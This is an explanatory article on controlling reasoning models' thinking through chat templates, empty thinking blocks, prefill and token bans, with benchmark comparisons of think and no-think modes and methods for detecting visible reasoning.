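# Changing a reasoning model's behaviour through prompt format, without retraining

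## What a reasoning model reads, and where its format can be changed

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out extended thinking before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, the thinking can run to many thousands of words. This takes time and money, so users often want less thinking, occasionally more, and none for simple requests. They could retrain the model, but changing the text around the question is much cheaper. A few characters at the right point in the input can stop, shorten, prolong or redirect the thinking, because a language model receives many of its settings as text, in the same stream as the question.

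### Tokens, training and hybrid models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word several. Some tokens only mark structure, such as the start of a turn in a conversation. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The sequence doesn't record where each token came from, so if a user writes the first sentence of the model's response, the model continues exactly as if it had written that sentence itself.

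Developers start with a base model, which they train only to predict the next token across a large body of text. It answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation of the text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, so that responses in the style of the examples become likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics, the scorer can be a rule-based verifier that checks only the final answer, and this kind of training has produced large gains together with long chains of thought (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2026).

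Many of the experiments on prompt format use Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, which anyone can download and run. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after the base model. The developers first fine-tuned the two largest models on long worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the third stage, called Thinking Mode Fusion, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The third stage made Qwen3 a hybrid reasoning model, meaning that the same weights can produce answers with or without a thinking phase, depending on a few tokens in the input. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the outputs of the large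 ones.

### The chat template

A chat template is the fixed pattern of special tokens that software wraps around a conversation before the model reads it. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses the prompt "Write a poem about the ocean." to compare Qwen3's two settings, think mode and no-think mode. A user who types this prompt sees the request and then a poem, while the model works through the following text from top to bottom.

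| Part of the text | Think mode | No-think mode |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the user's turn | a marker that opens a turn, then the word "user" | the same |
| Request | "Write a poem about the ocean." | the same |
| End of the user's turn | a marker that closes a turn | the same |
| Start of the model's turn | a marker that opens a turn, then the word "assistant" | the same |
| Last tokens before generation | nothing further | opening think tag, double line break, closing think tag, double line break |
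| What the model then writes | opening think tag, reasoning, closing think tag, poem | poem |

The text between the opening and closing tags is the thinking block. The closing tag, or end-of-thinking tag, normally marks the change from reasoning to answering, and everything the model writes after it belongs to the answering phase. In no-think mode, the template inserts an empty thinking block. This is an example of prefill, which is text supplied as the start of the model's response for the model to continue.

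The two prompts differ by exactly four tokens, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because each tag and each double line break counts as one token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* checked four sizes of Qwen3 on all 541 prompts of an instruction-following test and found that the user's words begin at the same position in both modes. So if the sampling settings are also equal, any systematic difference in behaviour has to come from the four tokens.

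Qwen's developers trained the model on this pattern. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the no-think examples had the flag /no_think in the user's message and an empty thinking block at the start of the response. Thinking is the default, but a user can switch to no-think mode by typing the flag, which leaves the model to produce the empty block, or by setting the enable_thinking option to false, which makes the template insert it.

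The template also determines how much of the model's earlier output it can read. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows that Qwen3's template keeps the thinking blocks that come after the user's latest message and deletes the earlier ones. The model can therefore still read its plan during a series of tool calls, but in a long conversation it mostly reads its old answers without the reasoning behind them.

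All of this is convention, and other developers chose differently. QwQ, an earlier Qwen model, has a template that ends with the opening think tag, so every response begins inside a thinking block. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, report that Olmo-3-7B's template does the same, whereas Qwen3-8B has to write the opening tag itself. Anyone who prefills a response needs to know which kind of template is in use, because a prefill copied from Qwen3 would open the block twice if the template already includes the tag. Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KAT-V1*, describe a hybrid model from the Chinese company Kuaishou that first writes a short judgement on whether the request needs reasoning, and then a token that switches thinking on or off.

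Switches of this sort were still standard in late 2026. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists the settings for recent open models. Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 keep the enable_thinking option, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no chat template and takes a thinking setting through a separate prompt encoder. In Qwen3.8 with thinking on, a reasoning setting also appears in the system turn, the block of standing instructions before the user's message. The four-token contrast therefore applies to Qwen3, and it would be rash to assume it holds for the successors without printing their rendered prompts.

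### What "training-free" covers

Papers often advertise these methods as training-free, meaning that whoever applies them leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term for a prompt format that mixes cues from think mode and no-think mode to get a thinking phase of medium length. The term doesn't cover the developer's earlier training of the model, which varies a good deal between interventions.

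Qwen3's empty thinking block needs no training by the user because Qwen's developers already trained the model to handle it. NoThinking applies a similar method to models whose standard template only opens a thinking block. In the version given in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), it prefills the block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and then closes it. It relies on the model carrying over what it learned from full thinking blocks to a nearly empty one. Qwen3's ability to answer from thinking that someone has cut short is an intermediate case. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes this ability as a by-product of training on both modes, which the developers never trained for directly. None of the three requires training by the user, but the first is probably the most dependable on its own model, and the other two probably need more checking on a new one.

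### Four places to intervene

The wording of the prompt is the most accessible place to change the format. A user can ask for a quick answer or for careful checking, and an operator can put the same request in the system prompt. The request changes the probabilities of what the model writes next but doesn't guarantee that it will comply. The /no_think flag is also part of the prompt's wording, but it differs from an ordinary request because the developers trained the model to respond to those exact characters.

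A prefilled opening acts one step later, in the model's own turn. An empty thinking block or a chosen first word is already in place when generation starts. The model still generates everything after that, so it can reason at length in its answer even if the thinking block is closed.

Software can also add text during generation by stopping the model partway, appending a few words and letting it continue. Qwen3's thinking budget uses this method. When the thinking reaches a length the user has set, the software inserts a sentence saying, in effect, that time is short and the model must answer now, followed by the end-of-thinking tag. This is technically prefill with a longer prefix, so anyone who can prefill a response can imitate it by stopping the model, adding the words to the partial response and sending it all back. A provider that refuses prefill therefore blocks this method too.

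The last option is to ban certain tokens. Before each token is picked, the software sets the probability of the banned ones to zero, so the model can never write "Wait", for example. This is a borderline case of changing the format, because it adds nothing to the text the model reads and belongs with decoding methods, the rules for picking the next token. But it targets the same cue words as the other options. Yang and colleagues mention a method named No-Wait that grew out of studies of words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

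### Who can do which

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can do all four, because they control the template, the response and the loop that picks tokens. Customers of a closed model can do only what the provider's interface allows, which by late 2026 was not much.

Anthropic's models probably contain a similar switch. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that the software writes the thinking configuration and the effort level into the prompt, but only Anthropic can write that part. Claude 4.6 and later models reject any request that ends in a prefilled response, and earlier models accept one only when thinking is off. Users cannot edit the reasoning afterwards either. The interface returns at most a summary, with the full text encrypted, and rejects requests that send back an altered thinking block, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. Starting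 with the interface version of October 21, 2026, requests that set temperature or related sampling controls also fail.

Customers can change only the wording of the prompt, the effort setting, which governs how much work the model puts into a response, and, on some models, whether thinking is on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists five effort levels for those two models, with "high" as the default, and gives no way to turn thinking off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the developer guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, describes a similar setting, which some models let customers set to "none" and others only as low as "low". The guide describes no way to prefill a response.

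| Model | Can a customer switch thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking before the response, and only at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No; "low" is the lowest effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with effort "none" |

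Each company's most capable listed model always thinks. Google sets its own rules for Gemini, which are best checked in its current documentation because rules differ between providers and change between model versions. Because of these restrictions, almost all experiments on prefill and inserted text use open-weight models, many of them small.

### The benchmarks and how to read them

Five tests recur in this research:

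- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students, with 30 questions a year across two papers.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; many studies use its "Diamond" subset.
- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems in arithmetic.
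- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems by date, so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data.

Strong current models score close to the maximum on several of these tests. In the main comparison of the 2025 *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the four reasoning models with MATH-500 scores got between 96.4% and 98.8%. The largest Qwen3 base model reached 94.4% on GSM8K before any of the four later stages of training. In July 2025 Zhan and colleagues reported 93.3% on the 2024 AIME. The tests are therefore of little use for ranking the best models, but they can still be used to compare two settings of one smaller model. In measurements by Zhu and colleagues, for instance, Qwen3-8B solves about three quarters of AIME problems in think mode and under a fifth in no-think mode.

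The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled response is correct. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, one run gives a rough estimate of this probability. On a 30-question AIME with one response per question, the standard error from sampling alone can be as large as 9 percentage points. Qwen's developers averaged 64 responses per question, which reduces that maximum to about 1 point. Neither figure includes the variation due to the examiners' choice of questions.

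Published comparisons of the two modes can also involve more than a change of format. For the scores in their report, Qwen's developers used a temperature of 0.6 in think mode and 0.7 in no-think mode, penalised repetition in no-think mode, and removed a restriction from the LiveCodeBench prompt when thinking was on. These choices are sensible for showing each mode at its best, but they mean that the gap between the two modes' scores is not purely the effect of four tokens. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, sampled both modes at the same temperature and with the same length limit.

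## Turning reasoning off with an empty thinking block

The most direct way to stop a reasoning model from thinking is to close its thinking block before it writes anything inside. Qwen3's no-think mode works this way, and Qwen's developers trained the model for it. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tried the same method, which they called NoThinking, on a model without that training, and it performed surprisingly well. Later studies have confirmed part of this result, but they have also found that some models keep reasoning anyway and that performance drops severely on some kinds of problem.

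### The procedure

Ma and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by its larger model R1. The distilled model normally fills its thinking block with thousands of tokens of trial and error, closes it, and writes up a solution. For NoThinking, the experimenter prefills the block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and closes it, so the model goes straight to its solution. On one AIME problem about logarithms, the normal response took 6,099 tokens and the NoThinking response took 373, and both reached the correct answer. The short response still derives the result line by line, but without the false starts and checks.

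In the published examples, the user's message changed along with the prefill. It asked the model to think carefully and reason step by step when thinking was on, and to answer without any thinking process when thinking was off. The measured effect is therefore the combined effect of the prefill and the request.

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped the stock sentence and made the end-of-thinking tag the first token after the opening tag. The result looks almost identical to the empty block in Qwen3's template, but R1-Distill models learned only from examples with long thoughts between the tags. Zhang and colleagues put the probability that such a model closes the block immediately at roughly zero, so the prefill gives the model a context it would almost never generate by itself.

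### The original results

Ma and colleagues used seven datasets. Four contain competition mathematics: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 (an easier contest) and the mathematics part of OlympiadBench. LiveCodeBench covers programming. MiniF2F and ProofNet require formal proofs, which the program Lean can check.

The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. To estimate it, an experimenter samples n responses to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes

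pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct response. Take n = 4 responses, of which c = 1 is correct, and k = 2. There are C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them miss the correct response, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here one quarter. The reported score is the average over all problems.

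With no limit on length, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than normal thinking. On the two proof datasets, it matched normal thinking at every number of attempts (k). The match is less impressive for ProofNet, where normal thinking solved only 5.5% of problems on the first attempt. On the other five datasets, NoThinking did worse on the first attempt (pass@1) and caught up only at the largest k, which was 16 or 64.

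Ma and colleagues then compared NoThinking with thinking at roughly equal token counts. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking 28.9%. NoThinking generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens. Around 3,500, thinking was better at pass@1, but NoThinking was ahead again from k = 2. LiveCodeBench was an exception, with thinking ahead at pass@1 even on small budgets, probably because the prefill hardly shortened the responses.

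### Many short attempts, with and without a verifier

A high pass@k is useful if something can pick out the correct response. Suppose a short attempt solves a given problem with probability 0.2. Eight independent attempts then contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, about 0.83. If one long attempt uses as much compute as eight short ones and succeeds with probability 0.6, the short attempts are the better choice. They can also run in parallel, so the user waits only for the longest of them. But if each short attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, the probability of at least one success in eight is only about 0.08, and the long attempt is much better.

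This strategy suits proofs because Lean rejects every wrong one. On MiniF2F, NoThinking scored 36.4% when Ma and colleagues used Lean to select among its samples, compared with 34.8% for a single full thinking response. It also cut waiting time, measured in tokens, by a factor of 6.5 and total tokens by a factor of 3.9. The savings on ProofNet were similar.

Without a verifier, NoThinking loses much of its advantage. The final answer can instead be chosen by majority vote, or by a vote weighted by the model's confidence, measured by how sharply its next-token probabilities concentrate on a few options. On AIME 2024 with a limit of 3,500 tokens, NoThinking's samples included a correct answer for 77% of the problems, but majority voting picked it for only 47% and weighted voting for 50%. Thinking got 43% and 47% under the same rules. The test has 30 problems, so NoThinking's lead is one problem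 in each case. Taking the single most confident response was much worse for NoThinking, at 20%. Voting doesn't work for programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

NoThinking's best result without a verifier was on OlympiadBench, where weighted voting over its samples scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for one full thinking response, and took a ninth of the waiting time. The user pays for every sample, so the cost doesn't fall ninefold.

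Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, repeated the idea on Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, a vote over five no-think responses of up to 1,024 tokens each scored 76.6%, and one thinking response of up to 4,096 tokens scored 71.0%. Both used about 2,600 tokens on average. Voting did not make up for a limit that left responses too little room to finish. With 512 tokens per response, the five-way vote scored 57.0%, while a single no-think response with a limit of 2,048 scored 68.4%.

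### What an equal token budget compares

NoThinking's score of 51.3 against 28.9 for thinking is the most striking result in the original paper, but it's easy to read too much into it because of how the budgets were equalised. Ma and colleagues measured the average length of NoThinking responses, then capped thinking slightly below it. When a thinking response hit the cap, the software closed the block and added "Final Answer:", so the model had to answer from whatever it had written so far. A model trained to explore for thousands of tokens was stopped after a few hundred, often while it was still exploring.

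Nie and colleagues measured how much of the gap comes from such truncation. They split the accuracy of think mode into two parts:

accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished responses) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of truncated responses)

where F is the share of responses that finish within the limit. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's thinking responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Among the truncated ones, 31.8% were correct, and even that took a script that salvaged an answer from the unfinished text. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%, compared with 93.1% in no-think mode. The 99.0% probably overstates what the truncated responses would have scored with more room, because responses that finish early tend to belong to easy questions. Still, most of the gap is clearly truncation.

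The gap closes as the token limit rises. On GSM8K, think mode caught up with no-think mode at 2,048 tokens, though it used an average of 744 tokens compared with 153. On MATH-500, no-think mode scored 68.4% and think mode 54.8% at 2,048 tokens, but think mode was ahead at 4,096, with 71.0% to no-think mode's 68.6%. Even 4,096 tokens can cut think mode short. Of 284 harder MATH-500 questions that Nie and colleagues passed on to a thinking stage, 55% still had unfinished reasoning at that limit. Larger models can need a higher limit because they may think for longer. At 4,096 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B still scored only 87.5% in think mode, compared with 98.0% in no-think mode.

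Lack of space to state the answer does not seem to fully explain thinking mode's low accuracy at small token budgets. Nie and colleagues let Qwen3-8B think for 256 tokens, then gave the unfinished reasoning to a separate no-think pass with its own 256 tokens. This scored 67.6% on GSM8K, while no-think mode alone scored 87.0% with 256 tokens in total, so unfinished reasoning was apparently worse than none. They also tried reserving the last 256 of 512 tokens for the answer, and accuracy stayed at 56.0%. This second result is harder to trust because the average length and the share of responses at the limit are also identical to those of the ordinary 512-token run, as if the reservation had never taken effect.

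The equal-budget comparison is the right one for users with a hard token limit, and it favours the empty block whenever that limit is well below the model's usual thinking length. It is weak evidence of how much thinking helps users who can let the model finish.

### Models that keep reasoning anyway

*The Zero-Step Thinking* re-tested NoThinking on three R1-Distill models without a tight budget, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its results for the two larger models differ sharply.

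| Model and test | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, NoThinking | Average tokens, thinking | Average tokens, NoThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% | 87.6% | 1,687 | 268 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 78.0% | 4,100 | 781 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 15,024 | 1,352 |
| 7B, GPQA Diamond | 47.5% | 19.2% | 8,447 | 688 |
| 32B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 95.9% | 1,453 | 1,280 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 3,462 | 3,550 |
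| 32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 60.0% | 11,155 | 13,933 |
| 32B, GPQA Diamond | 62.1% | 62.6% | 6,690 | 6,576 |

The 7B model stopped thinking, and its GPQA score fell below the 25% that random guessing would give on four-option questions. The 32B model lost almost no accuracy, but its responses were about as long as before, so it evidently went on reasoning after the closed block. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the larger model can do without thinking. Ma and colleagues saved at least half the tokens on the same 32B model. The most likely explanation for the difference is the wording of the prompts, because theirs told the model to skip the thinking and this one told it to reason.

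Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, gave the NoThinking prefill to QwQ-32B, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, and sorted the responses by hand into three types. In some, the model answered at once. In others, it resumed thinking and later wrote a second end-of-thinking tag. In the few remaining responses, it resumed thinking and never marked the end. The model answered at once on 71.9% of GSM8K questions but on only 23.6% of the harder MATH-500 questions.

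When QwQ did answer immediately, it was much less accurate. It got 37.8% of those GSM8K questions right, compared with 94.1% on the same questions with normal thinking. On MATH-500, the equivalent figures were 52.5% and 99.2%. Its overall score with the prefill was higher on MATH-500 (87.0%) than on the easier GSM8K (53.3%) because the prefill failed to stop it reasoning more often on MATH-500. The prompt may have made the losses worse by requiring the final answer to follow a fixed phrase. The immediate answers averaged about 30 tokens, far too few for the worked solutions that Ma and colleagues obtained.

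Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, concluded from similar results that models trained by reinforcement learning often reason despite the instruction, while models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning comply. The 32B result in the table contradicts this rule, as does a related experiment by Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. They inserted the end-of-thinking tag partway through the reasoning. The tag often failed to stop the fine-tuned R1-Distill-14B as well as QwQ-32B, but rarely failed on Qwen3-14B.

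Explicit training on the empty block helps, but reasoning can still appear in the answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote "wait" in its answer to an AIME problem after an empty block. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) discusses the same behaviour in models with further no-think training, and *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines whether it occurs in newer models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google.

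### When skipping the thinking is safe

Problem difficulty is the best-supported guide to when reasoning can be turned off. Zhang and colleagues compared both modes on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a generous limit of about 16,000 tokens and 16 responses per question. On levels 1 to 3 of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the empty block alone was about as accurate as thinking, and on level 1 it was slightly better. Thinking clearly improved accuracy only on the hardest problems. Without thinking, the smaller 1.5B model's accuracy fell even on GSM8K, from 79.0% to 69.8%, and on AIME 2024 it fell from 29.4% to 14.0%.

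The effect also depends on the task. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), turning thinking off lowered Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points on the logical reasoning questions of the American law-school admission test and barely affected reading comprehension. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt contained one worked example. Thinking helped far more in *Sanzaru* (2026), a cooperative game about a bomb whose state changes as the players act. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap.

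*The Zero-Step Thinking* found that models are unreliable at deciding for themselves which questions need thinking. When the 7B model had to state its confidence before thinking, it sent more than half of the GPQA questions to NoThinking, and accuracy fell from 47.5% to 29.3%. Methods that read the model's internal state kept accuracy within half a point on that test and saved between 2% and 21% of tokens. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by training the model to choose, but that goes beyond changing the prompt format.

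An alternative that takes little compute is to try no-think mode first with a token limit, then switch to think mode with a larger limit if the response doesn't finish. Nie and colleagues found that 88.8% of Qwen3-8B's no-think responses on GSM8K finished within 256 tokens, and 94.4% of those were correct. Switching to think mode for the rest barely improved on giving no-think mode 512 tokens, so this method is mainly useful for a mixture of easy and hard questions.

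An empty thinking block suits easy questions, tight token limits, and tasks such as formal proofs or code with good tests, where a program can pick a correct answer from many short attempts. For a hard problem with one attempt and no way to check the answer, it's better to leave thinking on and allow enough tokens for it to finish.

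## Checking that the reasoning has stopped

Some models keep reasoning after a closed thinking block, so anyone who switches thinking off needs to check the result. A response can still contain reasoning when the switch is off, the thinking block is absent and the response is short, so checking for these is not enough.

*Thinking Inertia* uses the question "42 + 79 = ?" to illustrate the problem. The responses below are invented examples of the kinds of response the paper distinguishes. None has a thinking block, and a model could write any of them with thinking off.

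| Response | What comes with the answer |
|---|---|
| 121 | Nothing |
| 42 + 80 − 1 = 121 | A calculation |
| The tens add up to 110 and the units to 11, which makes 121 in total. | A calculation |
| The answer is 121. | A stock phrase |
| Happy to help! I'll put the result at the very end so that it's easy to find. 121 | Filler |
| This is a sum of two two-digit numbers. 121 | A relevant remark, but no reasoning |

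The switch only changes the model's input, so the model can still write a calculation as ordinary text. A missing thinking block therefore doesn't rule out reasoning elsewhere in the response. Length is also an unreliable check, because "42 + 80 − 1 = 121" contains reasoning but is much shorter than the polite filler, which contains none.

Even a model with no thinking mode can reason at length. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version of Qwen3 released without a thinking mode. It averaged 9,932 tokens per response on AIME 2024. Adding the /no_think flag to the prompt reduced the average to 7,950 tokens, and accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%.

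Measuring length is enough for a user who only wants to save money. But a user who wants bare answers, or wants to know what a model can do without writing out its steps, has to check what the output says.

### Measuring visible reasoning

*Thinking Inertia* separates the final answer from the visible text before it and applies three measures.

The answer-only rate is the share of responses that contain a readable answer in the required format and nothing else of substance. In the table above, only "121" would count. The test is strict, so "The answer is 121." fails just as a page of algebra does.

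The relevance score measures how closely the text before the answer relates to the question. An embedding model turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Responses with no text before the answer score 0. On a question about US military spending, a 23-word response that gave the relevant percentage scored 0.90, and a 144-word response scored 0.83. The phrase "The correct answer is:" alone scored 0.31, so a response can score well above zero without containing any reasoning.

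The explicit-inference rate is the share of responses whose text contains at least one reasoning step, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 is given only the question and the response text, and assigns one of five labels: off-topic or generic, paraphrase, relevant without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. Only responses labelled explicit reasoning count, even if the reasoning is wrong. Because one step is enough, the measure can't distinguish a line of arithmetic from thousands of tokens of trial and error.

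To validate the measures, the researchers sampled 600 responses, and five people labelled the 402 that had text before the answer. Their judgements on explicit inference matched GPT-5.5's in 98.8% of the 600 cases, or about 98% without the 198 responses that had no such text, where agreement is automatic. The judgements of a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human labels in 96.7% of cases. The relevance score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human ratings. The answer-only measure matched a manual check for text before the answer on 565 of the 600 responses. The other 35 differed because the measure also requires the right answer format.

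All three measures cover only visible text. A model that writes only "121" has still done some computation to get there, and the measures don't capture how much or what kind. The provider of a closed model may also run reasoning that the user never sees. The researchers did not count a response as answer-only if the provider's interface indicated hidden reasoning, but they had to rely on what the interface reported. A bare answer from a closed model is therefore weak evidence that the request used little computation.

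### What models write with thinking off

The main experiment covered three sizes of Qwen3 (4B, 32B and 235B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini's lowest setting was "minimal", so its thinking was never fully off. The questions came in three answer formats, with two datasets for each:

- Yes/no questions came from BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, and StrategyQA, where the model has to combine several facts.
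- Multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro.
- Open-ended questions came from GSM8K and MATH, the competition dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn.

Every prompt asked for the final answer inside the typesetting command \boxed{}. The six settings differed only in the thinking switch and a short piece of added text.

| Setting | Thinking | Added text |
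|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | None |
| Thinking off | Off | None |
| Step by step | Off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft instruction | Off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| Strict instruction | Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefilled answer | Off | "The answer is \boxed{" at the start of the model's response |

With thinking off and no added text, the explicit-inference rate was 5.2% for yes/no questions, 45.6% for multiple choice and 99.7% for open-ended questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended responses. *Thinking Inertia* takes its title from this pattern, in which models still reason visibly with thinking off.

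The 99.9% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody had told the model to leave out its working in this setting, and a mathematics problem normally calls for some. In one of the responses included in that figure, Qwen3-4B solved a MATH problem in 84 words by rewriting 4 as 2² and comparing exponents. Most users would be happy to get this from no-think mode. But the result does mean that no-think scores on mathematics don't measure what a model can do without written reasoning.

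An ordinary request can also restore reasoning that had disappeared. On BoolQ, adding "Think step by step." reduced Qwen3-4B's answer-only rate from 98.1% to 2.3%, but its accuracy stayed at about 86%. On StrategyQA, the request raised the model's accuracy from 64.9% to 70.3%, close to the 72.2% it reached with thinking on. For Qwen3-32B, the request closed less than half of the corresponding gap on the same test. On GSM8K, the request made almost no difference to either model, presumably because both were already writing out their steps. GPT-5.4 was the main exception, as it mostly kept giving bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

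### Asking for the answer alone

The strict instruction reduced the rate of visible reasoning to 0.1% on yes/no questions and 5.4% on multiple choice, but only to 62.0% on open-ended questions. On the open-ended questions, the five models whose thinking was fully off gave only an answer about 40% of the time on average, up from near zero, and their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

These averages describe none of the five models well, as the results for each model show.

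| Model | GSM8K: answer-only rate | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: answer-only rate | MATH: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, relative to thinking off with no added text. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept writing out their steps, and their accuracy held. GPT-5.4 stopped writing them out almost every time and lost more than 20 points on both tests. Someone who checked only accuracy might conclude that Qwen3-235B doesn't need written reasoning, even though it was still writing out its steps.

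The answer-only rate is not enough by itself to check whether the reasoning has stopped. Under the soft instruction, none of Qwen3-32B's responses on the two mathematics tests counted as answer-only, because the model kept writing a short lead-in. Yet its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 51.8% on GSM8K and from 72.3% to 36.9% on MATH. Its average relevance score on MATH dropped from 0.85 to 0.31, about the score of "The correct answer is:". The instruction had evidently removed most of the reasoning and left the stock phrase. It lowered accuracy on MATH even more than the strict instruction did, which the model often failed to follow there.

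### Prefilling the answer

Prefilling the start of the answer keeps a model from reasoning before it answers more reliably than an instruction does. When the response already begins "The answer is \boxed{", the next thing the model writes goes inside the answer box. A test on the three Qwen models and DeepSeek scored whatever appeared in that first box, even if the model corrected itself later. Average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended questions, by 18 points on multiple choice, and by 9 points on yes/no questions.

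The prefill often moved the reasoning instead of preventing it. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-4B reasoned after the first box in 98.9% of its responses. This was too late to affect the scored answer, which was correct only 18.6% of the time. Across the four models, about one in six open-ended responses contained a later box that differed from the first. Qwen3-235B had a much higher answer-only rate, 94.5%, but the measure excludes everything inside the first box. In one GSM8K response, that box contained the calculation "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160". The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so 94.5% is best treated as an upper limit on how often the model answered without written reasoning.

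Part of DeepSeek's drop in accuracy comes from formatting. In about 23% of its open-ended responses, the first box was empty, unclosed or otherwise unreadable, and the researchers scored these as wrong. The Qwen models had almost no such failures and still got only 18.6% to 40.7% of open-ended questions right, so formatting can't explain most of the overall drop. The comparison is a little uneven, because the prefill runs used a different version of DeepSeek and, for the two smaller Qwen models, fewer questions and a higher token limit.

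The position of the phrase matters a great deal. When the researchers put an answer prefix at the end of the user's message instead of prefilling it in the model's response, Qwen3-32B scored 93.6% on GSM8K, almost the same as with no added text, and gave no answer-only responses. A prefill commits the model to an answer before it has written any working, whereas the model can still write its working first when the prefix is in the user's message.

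### The effect of the answer format

In the main experiment, the questions in the three answer formats also differed in subject. The open-ended questions were all mathematics, while the yes/no questions were mostly about facts and reading. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, the researchers took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and wrote two more versions of each. The yes/no version proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and the open-ended version removed the options. Qwen3-32B answered all three versions with thinking off.

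| Format | Accuracy | Answer-only rate | Explicit-inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple choice (original) | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Open-ended | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

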